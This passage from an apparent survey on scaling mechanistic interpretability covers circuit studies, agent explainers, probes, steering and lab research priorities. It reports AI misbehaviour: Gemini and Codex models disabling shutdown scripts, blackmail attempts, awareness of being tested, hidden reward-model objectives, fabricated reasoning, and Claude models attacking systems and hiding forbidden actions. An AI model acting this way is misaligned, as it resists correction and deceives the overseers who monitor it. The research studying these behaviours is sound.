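The unexplained share can also grow. Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder had a reconstruction error of 11.5% for an 18-layer research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though the Haiku transcoder had three times as many features and used more of them at once. Two models can't establish a trend, and adding more features might reduce the error. But Ameisen and colleagues also noticed that features became narrower as the transcoder grew, which gives a person more of them to group together.

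### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) was the first serious attempt at circuit analysis in a model as large as Chinchilla. It studied a behaviour that smaller models lacked. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Chinchilla gave the letter of the right option 68% of the time. Versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers instead, so it had a little of the knowledge but could not use it to choose the right letter. No circuit from either of the smaller versions could therefore have explained how Chinchilla chose the right letter.

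The components' contributions to the logits add up, so the researchers could measure every component's direct effect in a single run. Averaged over 128 prompts, 45 of the 5,200 components supplied 80% of the total positive effect. Patching all 45 together recovered most of Chinchilla's performance on six topics, which the researchers had picked because the model does well on them.

The most interesting of the 45 were the Correct Letter heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and copy it. An earlier head brings these heads information from the text of that option. To find out how the heads recognise the letter, the researchers compressed their queries and keys to three dimensions without harming performance. The researchers guessed that these dimensions encode "Nth item in a list".

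Tests with altered prompts partly supported that guess. Changing the punctuation between options made no significant difference. When random capitals replaced A, B, C and D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. When numbers replaced the letters, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, and Chinchilla itself did badly. The heads apparently respond both to an option's place in the list and to the particular letters A to D.

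The tools for locating the important heads scaled better than the researchers' understanding of those heads. The evidence for earlier parts of the circuit was preliminary, and nobody looked inside the 13 MLP blocks among the 45 components.

### The same circuits across Pythia sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) asked whether we can learn anything about a larger model from a circuit found in a small one. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for four simple tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They repeated the search at many points during training on 300 billion tokens.

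Individual heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped after 30 billion, while other heads took over. But the procedure for indirect object identification (IOI) stayed the same. At each step, the researchers measured how much of the possible effect came from the expected type of head. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer.

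The procedure was also similar across sizes, with small differences. For example, the 160-million-parameter circuit lacked the Duplicate Token Heads found in the larger ones. Larger models used more components, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to study a small model first, but small models can do all the tasks tested, and the models came from one family with the same training data. The researchers left out the circuits of the 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter models because of the computation required. They also warn that harder tasks allow a greater variety of algorithms. For Chinchilla's choice of letters, there is no circuit in a smaller model to start from.

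### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

Architecture may matter more than size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares Pythia with Qwen2.5, whose models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, 28 heads share four sets. The table shows how many removals are needed to cause 80% of the possible damage to a behaviour.

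| Model | IOI | Induction | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that many large models may be easier to study than researchers assume, since most now share keys and values in this way. The numbers are striking but hard to compare across models, because removing one shared set in the larger Qwen model disturbs seven heads at once, so a single removal does more there than in Pythia. In both Qwen models, the decisive part for IOI and for facts was in the very first layer, and removing it may damage almost everything the model does. Removing a random head from the middle of the network did no harm, but only testing the first-layer removal on unrelated tasks would show whether its damage is general. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two families differ in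 their training, so only matched models could isolate the effect of attention.

Circuits may also fail to carry over between models of similar size. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that circuits differed across architectures at around 1 billion parameters. If they also differ above 70 billion, researchers would have to analyse each leading model separately. The paper suggests that broader regularities might still hold within a class of models, such as mixture-of-experts.

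Anthropic has applied circuit methods to commercial models whose sizes it does not publish. Some of this work returned to the behaviour studied in Chinchilla. Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku did not show how the model picks the right option, but Anthropic later traced part of that step to matching features in the queries and keys, in the study of harm pressure. This account is more specific than "Nth item in a list", but still incomplete. In Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used an attribution graph to explain one misreported sum. These studies show that circuit analysis can be useful for explaining individual, narrow behaviours in a leading model.

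In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) report circuits of up to 347 nodes in models as large as the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The circuits leave out attention heads, and the paper lists circular validation among its limitations, so it is weak evidence that whole circuits can be extracted at that size.

### AI agents as circuit researchers

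If human time is the main limit, AI agents could save much of it. General coding agents can already search for a circuit when told to, according to *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Explaining what each part of the circuit does is harder, and people make mistakes at it too. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled one feature as "the sum ends in 5" when it detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

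Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, measured how well agents explain circuits that researchers have already located. They used 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, so the right explanation was available. Their agent, HyVE, handles one component at a time:

1. It plans an observation, writes code to inspect the component's activations or attention, and summarises what it sees.
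2. It proposes what the component does.
3. It designs an intervention that could refute the proposal, and runs it.
4. If the result refutes the proposal, it returns to step 2 with that idea ruled out.

The agent then sorts each component into one of five roles, such as combining two values, and describes the whole task. Two of the models that ran the agent, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded the written answers. The researchers kept the lower of the two grades, partly to limit a model's bias towards its own work.

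| Model running the agent | Right role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Right task | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The agents were right far more often than the 44% they would have scored by always naming the most common role, but they were still far from reliable. The stronger models usually began with sensible hypotheses but failed later because of incomplete tests, broken code or unresolved questions. More capable models have appeared since and would probably score higher.

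The circuits had only about two components on average, and an agent is more likely to make at least one error in a larger circuit. If it identifies each component's role correctly 79% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every role in a ten-component circuit right about 9% of the time. On a real ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight components correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right.

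Scores on real circuits can also overstate an agent's ability. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 explain six circuits that people had already explained, the largest with 64 heads in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Its explanations were competitive with the published ones but did not consistently match them. However, the model appeared to have memorised at least one of the published results, and it could guess others from superficial clues.

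Letting the agent design its own experiments did not consistently improve on showing the model a fixed set of results once. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component, so the 45 components in Chinchilla would take about 640 calls, which is manageable. This suggests that reliability is a bigger obstacle than the amount of work.

Some disagreements came from the human explanations. Researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. Agreement with experts is therefore an imperfect measure of accuracy, even without memorisation.

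Agents do better with narrower questions, such as describing single neurons, where Goodfire's descriptions reached 95% detection accuracy. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that ties each proposed feature label to specific tests and records the results.

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports cutting the initial analysis of attribution graphs from hours to minutes. It used prompts about facts and did not causally test the resulting explanations. Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, note that these circuits can still have thousands of nodes for a short prompt.

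Other steps need automating too. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), the need to write well-matched prompt pairs is the main practical obstacle that has limited circuit searches mostly to a few standard tasks. It offers templates that turn existing datasets into such pairs.

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), experts rated machine-generated hypotheses about agent behaviour that lasts through a whole training run. They preferred hypotheses from a language model to those built from single features or groups of features. The ratings measured whether a hypothesis was worth exploring and easy to apply, not whether it was true.

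### Whether goals scale better than circuits

Some teams with access to the largest models no longer make complete decomposition their main aim. Google DeepMind's team moved towards problems where it could measure practical progress, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic towards near-term safety work and studying models at different levels of abstraction, including the level of goals.

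A goal might stay simple even as the number of circuits that serve it grows. In the rhyming experiments, the planned word "rabbit" influenced the words that led up to it, so one fact about the model helps to explain a whole line. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning was misleading. The model had a target answer and worked backwards to make up an intermediate value that would lead to it. "It is aiming for this answer" would summarise that behaviour better than a list of arithmetic features.

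Reading a model's goals may also take little computation once researchers know where to look. Reading one direction takes a normal run of the model plus one multiplication for each entry in the residual stream, or 768 multiplications in GPT-2 small and 8,192 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Steering takes about as little. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites the steering experiments on test awareness as a case where a simple method worked better than complex ones. Finding the right direction and establishing what it represents are still the hard parts.

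Another hope is that more capable models will be more coherent, so that a single outcome explains what they do in many situations. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier research that found no evidence of planning in small language models and tentative signs of more look-ahead in larger ones. But a model could plan further ahead without having one stable goal, and a capable model could also be better at switching goals to suit the prompt. Even the small maze network seemed to have several goals.

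If a goal is spread over many parts of a network, there may be no single direction that represents it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned ahead or the transcoder had missed the plan. Failing to find a goal with this method therefore doesn't show that the model lacks one, and the method may miss more in larger models.

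Observers can also read goals into behaviour, because almost any sequence of actions fits some goal proposed afterwards. A person who groups features under a name such as "wants approval" is making a similar choice of interpretation. Whatever the model's size, the proposed goal has to predict new behaviour better than a set of habits does. This is harder to test in larger models, which have more possible habits to rule out.

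Planted goals give an optimistic picture of how easy goals are to find. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to please reward models. Its features for reward-model biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, and they received direct input from features that mark such conversations. Lindsey and colleagues think training probably tied the objective to the assistant character because that was the simplest solution. This link helps an auditor find the goal, but a goal that formed gradually over varied training might not have one.

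Checking whether a model has a proposed goal may also become harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These changes make internal evidence about goals more valuable, but they also take away some of the written reasoning that researchers have used to check that evidence.

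### Which claims researchers have tested at scale

| Claim | Example of a test in a larger model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard methods can locate important components | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | Yes, for the last steps of one behaviour |
| A procedure found in a small model also appears in larger ones | Pythia, up to 2.8 billion parameters | Mostly, for IOI |
| Agents can explain the parts of a known circuit | Llama 3 8B | Up to 8 of 10 components |
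| Editing a represented target redirects behaviour | Claude Opus 4.6 | Often, within one line or one answer |
| A goal explains a long task better than separate habits do | Claude models in the security incidents | Inferred mainly from actions and written reasoning |

None of the experiments on rhymes, rewarded numbers and the hidden objective compared models of different sizes while keeping the goal and method the same, so they can't show whether goal-level explanations get better or worse with scale. Researchers could test this more directly by training the same goal into small and large models from one family, using varied tasks so that the goal isn't tied to a single cue. Other researchers, who did not know the goal, would then look for it and predict what each model would do when its usual means of reaching that goal were unavailable. Repeating the test with ten-step and thousand-step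 tasks would separate the effect of model size from that of the behaviour's length.

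## Choosing between a circuit, a general decomposition and a simpler tool

A developer who notices something wrong with a large model can investigate it in many ways, and the right one depends on the task. Tracing a circuit is among the slowest. Simpler tools include reading the model's output, changing the prompt, training a probe and steering the model.

| Tool | Explaining one odd output | Fixing a known fault | Searching for unknown faults | Showing that a fault is absent |
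|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting and reading transcripts | Cheap tests of each suspected cause | Sometimes enough alone | Finds faults that show in the text | Limits the failure rate on similar prompts |
| Probe | Checks whether the activations contain one suspected fact | Detects the fault as it happens | Little use without labelled examples | An alarm that can miss cases |
| Steering | Tests whether a suspected concept matters | Suppresses the fault without retraining | Little use without a known concept | Tests whether good results depend on a suspected cause |
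| Feature list | Suggests causes nobody had considered | Seldom beats a probe or steering | Its main strength | Little, because the list is incomplete |
| Circuit | Shows the steps | Shows where to intervene | Little use without a chosen behaviour | Proofs, but only for small networks |

The tools also differ in what they require and how long their effects last. A probe needs labelled data and some training. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers on practical uses of interpretability, recommends following a probe with a causal test such as patching. Steering changes a model only while it runs, whereas editing its weights is permanent.

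### Explaining one odd output

Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained one worrying behaviour without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal, running a command to get each new one. Its instructions included a warning that the machine would shut down before the model could finish them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. One possible explanation was a drive for self-preservation.

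Nanda, Engels and colleagues started with Gemini's written reasoning, because methods that use activations required a lot of resources to apply to such a large model. The reasoning suggested that Gemini was confused. It couldn't both finish the problems and let the machine shut down, and it sometimes put the problems first. The researchers then told Gemini in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, and it always complied.

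The change of prompt is the stronger evidence, because a model with a strong drive to keep running would still have had a reason to disable the script after the change. But Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation doesn't cover every model. Nanda, Engels and colleagues guess that models specialised for coding treat the script as a puzzle to solve, but they can't check this because the models are closed.

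Internal evidence is more useful when the text fits two explanations equally well. Claude Opus 4.6's misreported sum was one such case, and the prompt was short enough to trace with an attribution graph.

A graph is a poor place to start for most odd outputs, since Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of their prompts. It makes sense to read the transcript first, then change the prompt to test each suspected cause, and trace a circuit only if a specific question about the model's internal steps remains.

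### Fixing a known fault

Someone who already knows which concept is causing trouble can usually write prompts that contain it and prompts that don't. That is enough to make a steering vector. To stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising safety tests, Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between two kinds of prompt and subtracted it:

v = h("you are in a test") − h("you are talking to a real user")

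h′ = h − αv

Here α sets the strength of the intervention. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better. This surprised Nanda, Engels and colleagues, who would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer against an abstract concept like this one.

The method is simple, but checking that it worked is harder. Several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it attempt blackmail, so not mentioning tests was weak evidence that the model had stopped noticing them. A vector might also cause the blackmail directly, by containing something related to misbehaviour. Nanda, Engels and colleagues don't think this happened here, but they consider it important to rule out.

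SAEs also did badly as a basis for probes. An ordinary linear probe estimates the probability that a concept is present from the whole activation h, while a sparse SAE probe uses only a few of the feature strengths f:

ordinary probe: p = σ(w · h + b)

SAE probe: p = σ(w · f + b), with most entries of w equal to zero

In these formulas, σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Google DeepMind's team found that a probe restricted to a few interpretable features generally worked no better than an ordinary probe on kinds of text that were not in its training data. The team had expected the restricted probe to be more robust, since an ordinary probe can rely on any pattern that happens to separate the training examples. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

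At least one study, by Nguyen and colleagues, is a partial exception. In it, SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information such as names and addresses, but did worse on English-only data.

*AxBench*, a benchmark that Stanford University researchers published in 2025, compared methods for detecting and steering concepts in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Prompting steered the models better than any other method. Simple differences between average activations were among the best ways to detect a concept, and SAEs were not competitive at either task. A developer who controls the prompt should try changing it first. Steering through activations is more useful when the model might recognise that a prompt is contrived, as it does with safety tests.

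A feature list is more valuable when nobody has good examples of the behaviour without the fault. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using data with no male nurses or female professors, so it had no examples that separated profession from gender. Removing gender-related features largely repaired the classifier. Training on balanced data is still better when such data is available.

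It is also possible to keep the model from learning the unwanted cue. In a project that Google DeepMind researchers supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang removed the directions for unwanted concepts from the activations during training. If the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that represent those concepts, the operation is

h′ = h − VVᵀh

Without these directions, the model has to fit the training data another way. The method prevented emergent misalignment without changing the data. Someone still has to identify the unwanted concept, and the researchers discarded several other ideas before they found one that worked.

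Circuits can show where to repair a model. In Anthropic's work on harm pressure, for example, researchers found a single refusal feature that they could suppress. A steering vector, computed from the same questions with and without the harmful statement, would be a simpler method to compare with the circuit. Disabling whole attention heads or MLP blocks is riskier, because the circuits they form for different tasks overlap so much.

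### Searching for unknown faults

Probes and steering vectors need a concept to start from, so they can't help much when nobody knows what is wrong. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's tests missed this serious fault, and the company learned of it from users after the release. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* cites the case as a reason to look inside models, an approach the company has a commercial interest in promoting. But users noticed the fault just by reading the answers, so better tests of the model's behaviour might also have caught it.

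Researchers have found things in feature lists that they weren't looking for. While using SAEs to study why language models invent facts, Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso found features that were active on a name only if the model knew facts about it, and others that were active only if it didn't. Steering with these features made the model invent an answer where it would have admitted ignorance, or claim ignorance where it knew the answer. Nanda, Engels and colleagues point out that many steering vectors could disrupt a model's admissions of ignorance. The steering result is more convincing because Ferrando and Obeso did not use refusals to answer when they searched for the features.

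Nanda describes the main lesson of the team's SAE research as being that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations for something puzzling, but simple probes and steering vectors beat them when the researcher already has a concept in mind. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are also useful for this open-ended search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA texts mention traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the model can infer them from the conversation. Someone worried about privacy or discrimination might not have thought to train a probe for each trait.

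Another option is to read a lot of text. Google DeepMind's team looked through transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning and found some awareness of being evaluated, along with signs of frustration such as "My trust in reality is fading". They found this work much less productive before they had a specific aim.

The best numerical comparison, *AuditBench*, favours tools that use only text. Its hidden behaviours were meant to affect what the models say, so it may underrate tools for finding faults that seldom show in the output. A sensible search would still start with text, then use a feature list or an NLA to suggest further possibilities. Each suggestion then needs a test that doesn't depend on the feature's label. Nanda, Engels and colleagues consider an increase in blackmail after steering better evidence than a feature that has an effect and seems from its examples to represent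 test awareness.

### Showing that a fault is absent

A tool that finds faults can fail to find one for many reasons, so assurance is the hardest of the four jobs. With ordinary testing, it is at least possible to calculate how much a clean result means. If a fault occurs with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no faults in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate:

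p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 ordinary runs, which puts the upper limit on its blackmail rate at about 1.7%. When Anthropic's researchers removed the directions related to tests and fiction, the rate was 7.2%. The limit applied only to situations that the model could recognise as tests, so more runs of the same kind would have lowered it without making it more relevant to real use.

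Steering can therefore show that a model's good behaviour is falsely reassuring, but only if someone has guessed what that behaviour depends on. It can't rule out that the behaviour also depends on something else.

A probe can check every conversation while the model is in use. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves deception, and a probe flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones. Fewer than one in 100 flagged conversations would be deceptive, so the probe would work better as a first filter than as a final judgement. The 95% detection rate would also have been measured on known examples of deception. Nanda, Engels and colleagues warn that a lie detector could score perfectly by recognising explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception.

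If an SAE has no feature for a concept, the network may still represent it. Larger SAEs have features for concepts that smaller ones left in the reconstruction error, so a dangerous concept could be in that error too. A circuit may also be incomplete, because the network may have a backup route that produces the behaviour even after researchers remove the one they found. Hadad and colleagues' proofs avoid some of these problems, but only for small networks.

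Complete reverse-engineering was attractive partly because it seemed that someone who understood every mechanism in a model could be certain that none of them was deceptive. Nanda now considers this too narrow a reason for doing interpretability. For models in use today, the best assurance available comes from combining several imperfect checks that fail in different ways, and it falls well short of proof.

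### Google DeepMind's change of approach

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. They judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of active features, and the team's newer designs did better on this measure. The team thought this taught them little, because nobody knew how small the error had to be or what a smaller error would allow people to do. They learned far more by trying to use SAEs for particular tasks, which is how they found the weaknesses of SAEs in probing and unlearning.

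In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer models completely. They now choose a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. They then find a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model on which progress should reflect progress towards that goal. They try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only when those fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team recommends checking after about two weeks whether the findings help to make a successful prediction or perform a task.

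They doubt complete reverse-engineering partly because SAEs have persistent errors and self-repair obscures the results of ablation. Behaviour now also depends on long chains of sampled text and calls to outside tools, which make the full algorithm much more complicated. They suspect that a network has some clear structure, which explains the most important influences on its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. The successes so far have come from this clear structure.

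They accept that, strictly speaking, this means giving up on the original aim. They still consider complete reverse-engineering one reasonable bet among several, and say they can't rule out its success. Their recommendation is about what an additional researcher should do now.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team also used to aim mainly at decomposing models completely. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that over the previous year the team had shifted towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

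Google DeepMind and Anthropic have reached similar priorities for partly different reasons. Google DeepMind's argument is mostly about how researchers can tell whether they are making progress. Anthropic's is more about the need to explain its models' behaviour, since they have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey adds that such investigations often depend on the model's reasoning when it acted.

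They also place different weight on the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team found it remarkably convenient and powerful, and reading it was enough to explain the shutdown case. Anthropic's team worries that it is becoming less informative. If that continues, reading the transcript first will still be easy but will solve fewer cases, and researchers will have to rely more on tools that read activations. Some of these tools already take little compute to run. The J++ lens, for example, is a single linear map at each layer, so Anthropic can use it wherever it used the original lens.

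### The case against judging by tasks

Some critics think that this approach will gradually replace understanding with control. A project can improve a safety measure without teaching researchers how a model works, and vice versa. Research on a model's internals takes more effort than prompting, but under this approach it has to compete with prompting on the same measure. Only projects that beat the simple methods will then survive, even if others taught researchers more.

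These critics see NLAs as an example. An NLA may help an auditor find a hidden objective, but nobody can tell which part of an activation produced which part of the text, and the text may describe thoughts that the model never had. On this view, a higher success rate in audits would be weak evidence that anyone understands the model.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues reply that a task can test understanding directly. For example, researchers can try to identify a model's hidden goal, or find the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively. In another such test, researchers removed a single direction thought to control refusal, and the model complied with harmful requests, as expected.

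This answers the criticism only where researchers choose tasks of that kind. The main example from Nanda, Engels and colleagues, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against test awareness, is not such a task, and they describe it as using a model's internals for control rather than understanding. The steering made a broken safety test useful again, which is a good reason to value it, but it left most of the mechanism unexplained.

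Another objection is that the approach could prevent major discoveries. One reader argues in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it is almost impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have foreseen how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories.

The team agrees that some researchers should work this way but disagrees about how many. They think curiosity-driven work is already more common than its value justifies because researchers enjoy it, though they find it hard to tell how many people are really attempting complete reverse-engineering.

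The history of the steering experiment gives the objection some support. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, it began when Anthropic's researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not especially helpful along the way. In another project that Lindsey supervised, researchers spent a month or two asking what a model's "assistant" character is before they found a direction that seemed to represent it. They arrived at a measurable question only after that: whether strengthening the direction would make the model harder to manipulate. Nanda, Engels and colleagues attribute some of this success to unusual access to new models and good judgement about what to pursue, which many researchers lack.

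### Whether full understanding is closer than it looks

Cammarata's claim that most neurons are already readable challenges the assumption that complete understanding is far away. The claim has attracted commercial interest, though that isn't evidence that it is right. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

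If the claim holds, it weakens one of Google DeepMind's reasons for changing course, because studying neurons directly introduces no reconstruction error. The other reasons would remain, since self-repair would still complicate ablation and long tasks would still involve thousands of runs of the network.

Both sides could accept a test in which two groups of auditors investigate models with hidden faults, given equal time and computing power. One group would use neuron descriptions, and the other would use only prompts and transcripts. If the first group did clearly better, that would be evidence that readable neurons help people understand what a model is doing. It would also meet Google DeepMind's standard, since Nanda, Engels and colleagues say they would welcome a complex method that demonstrably works.
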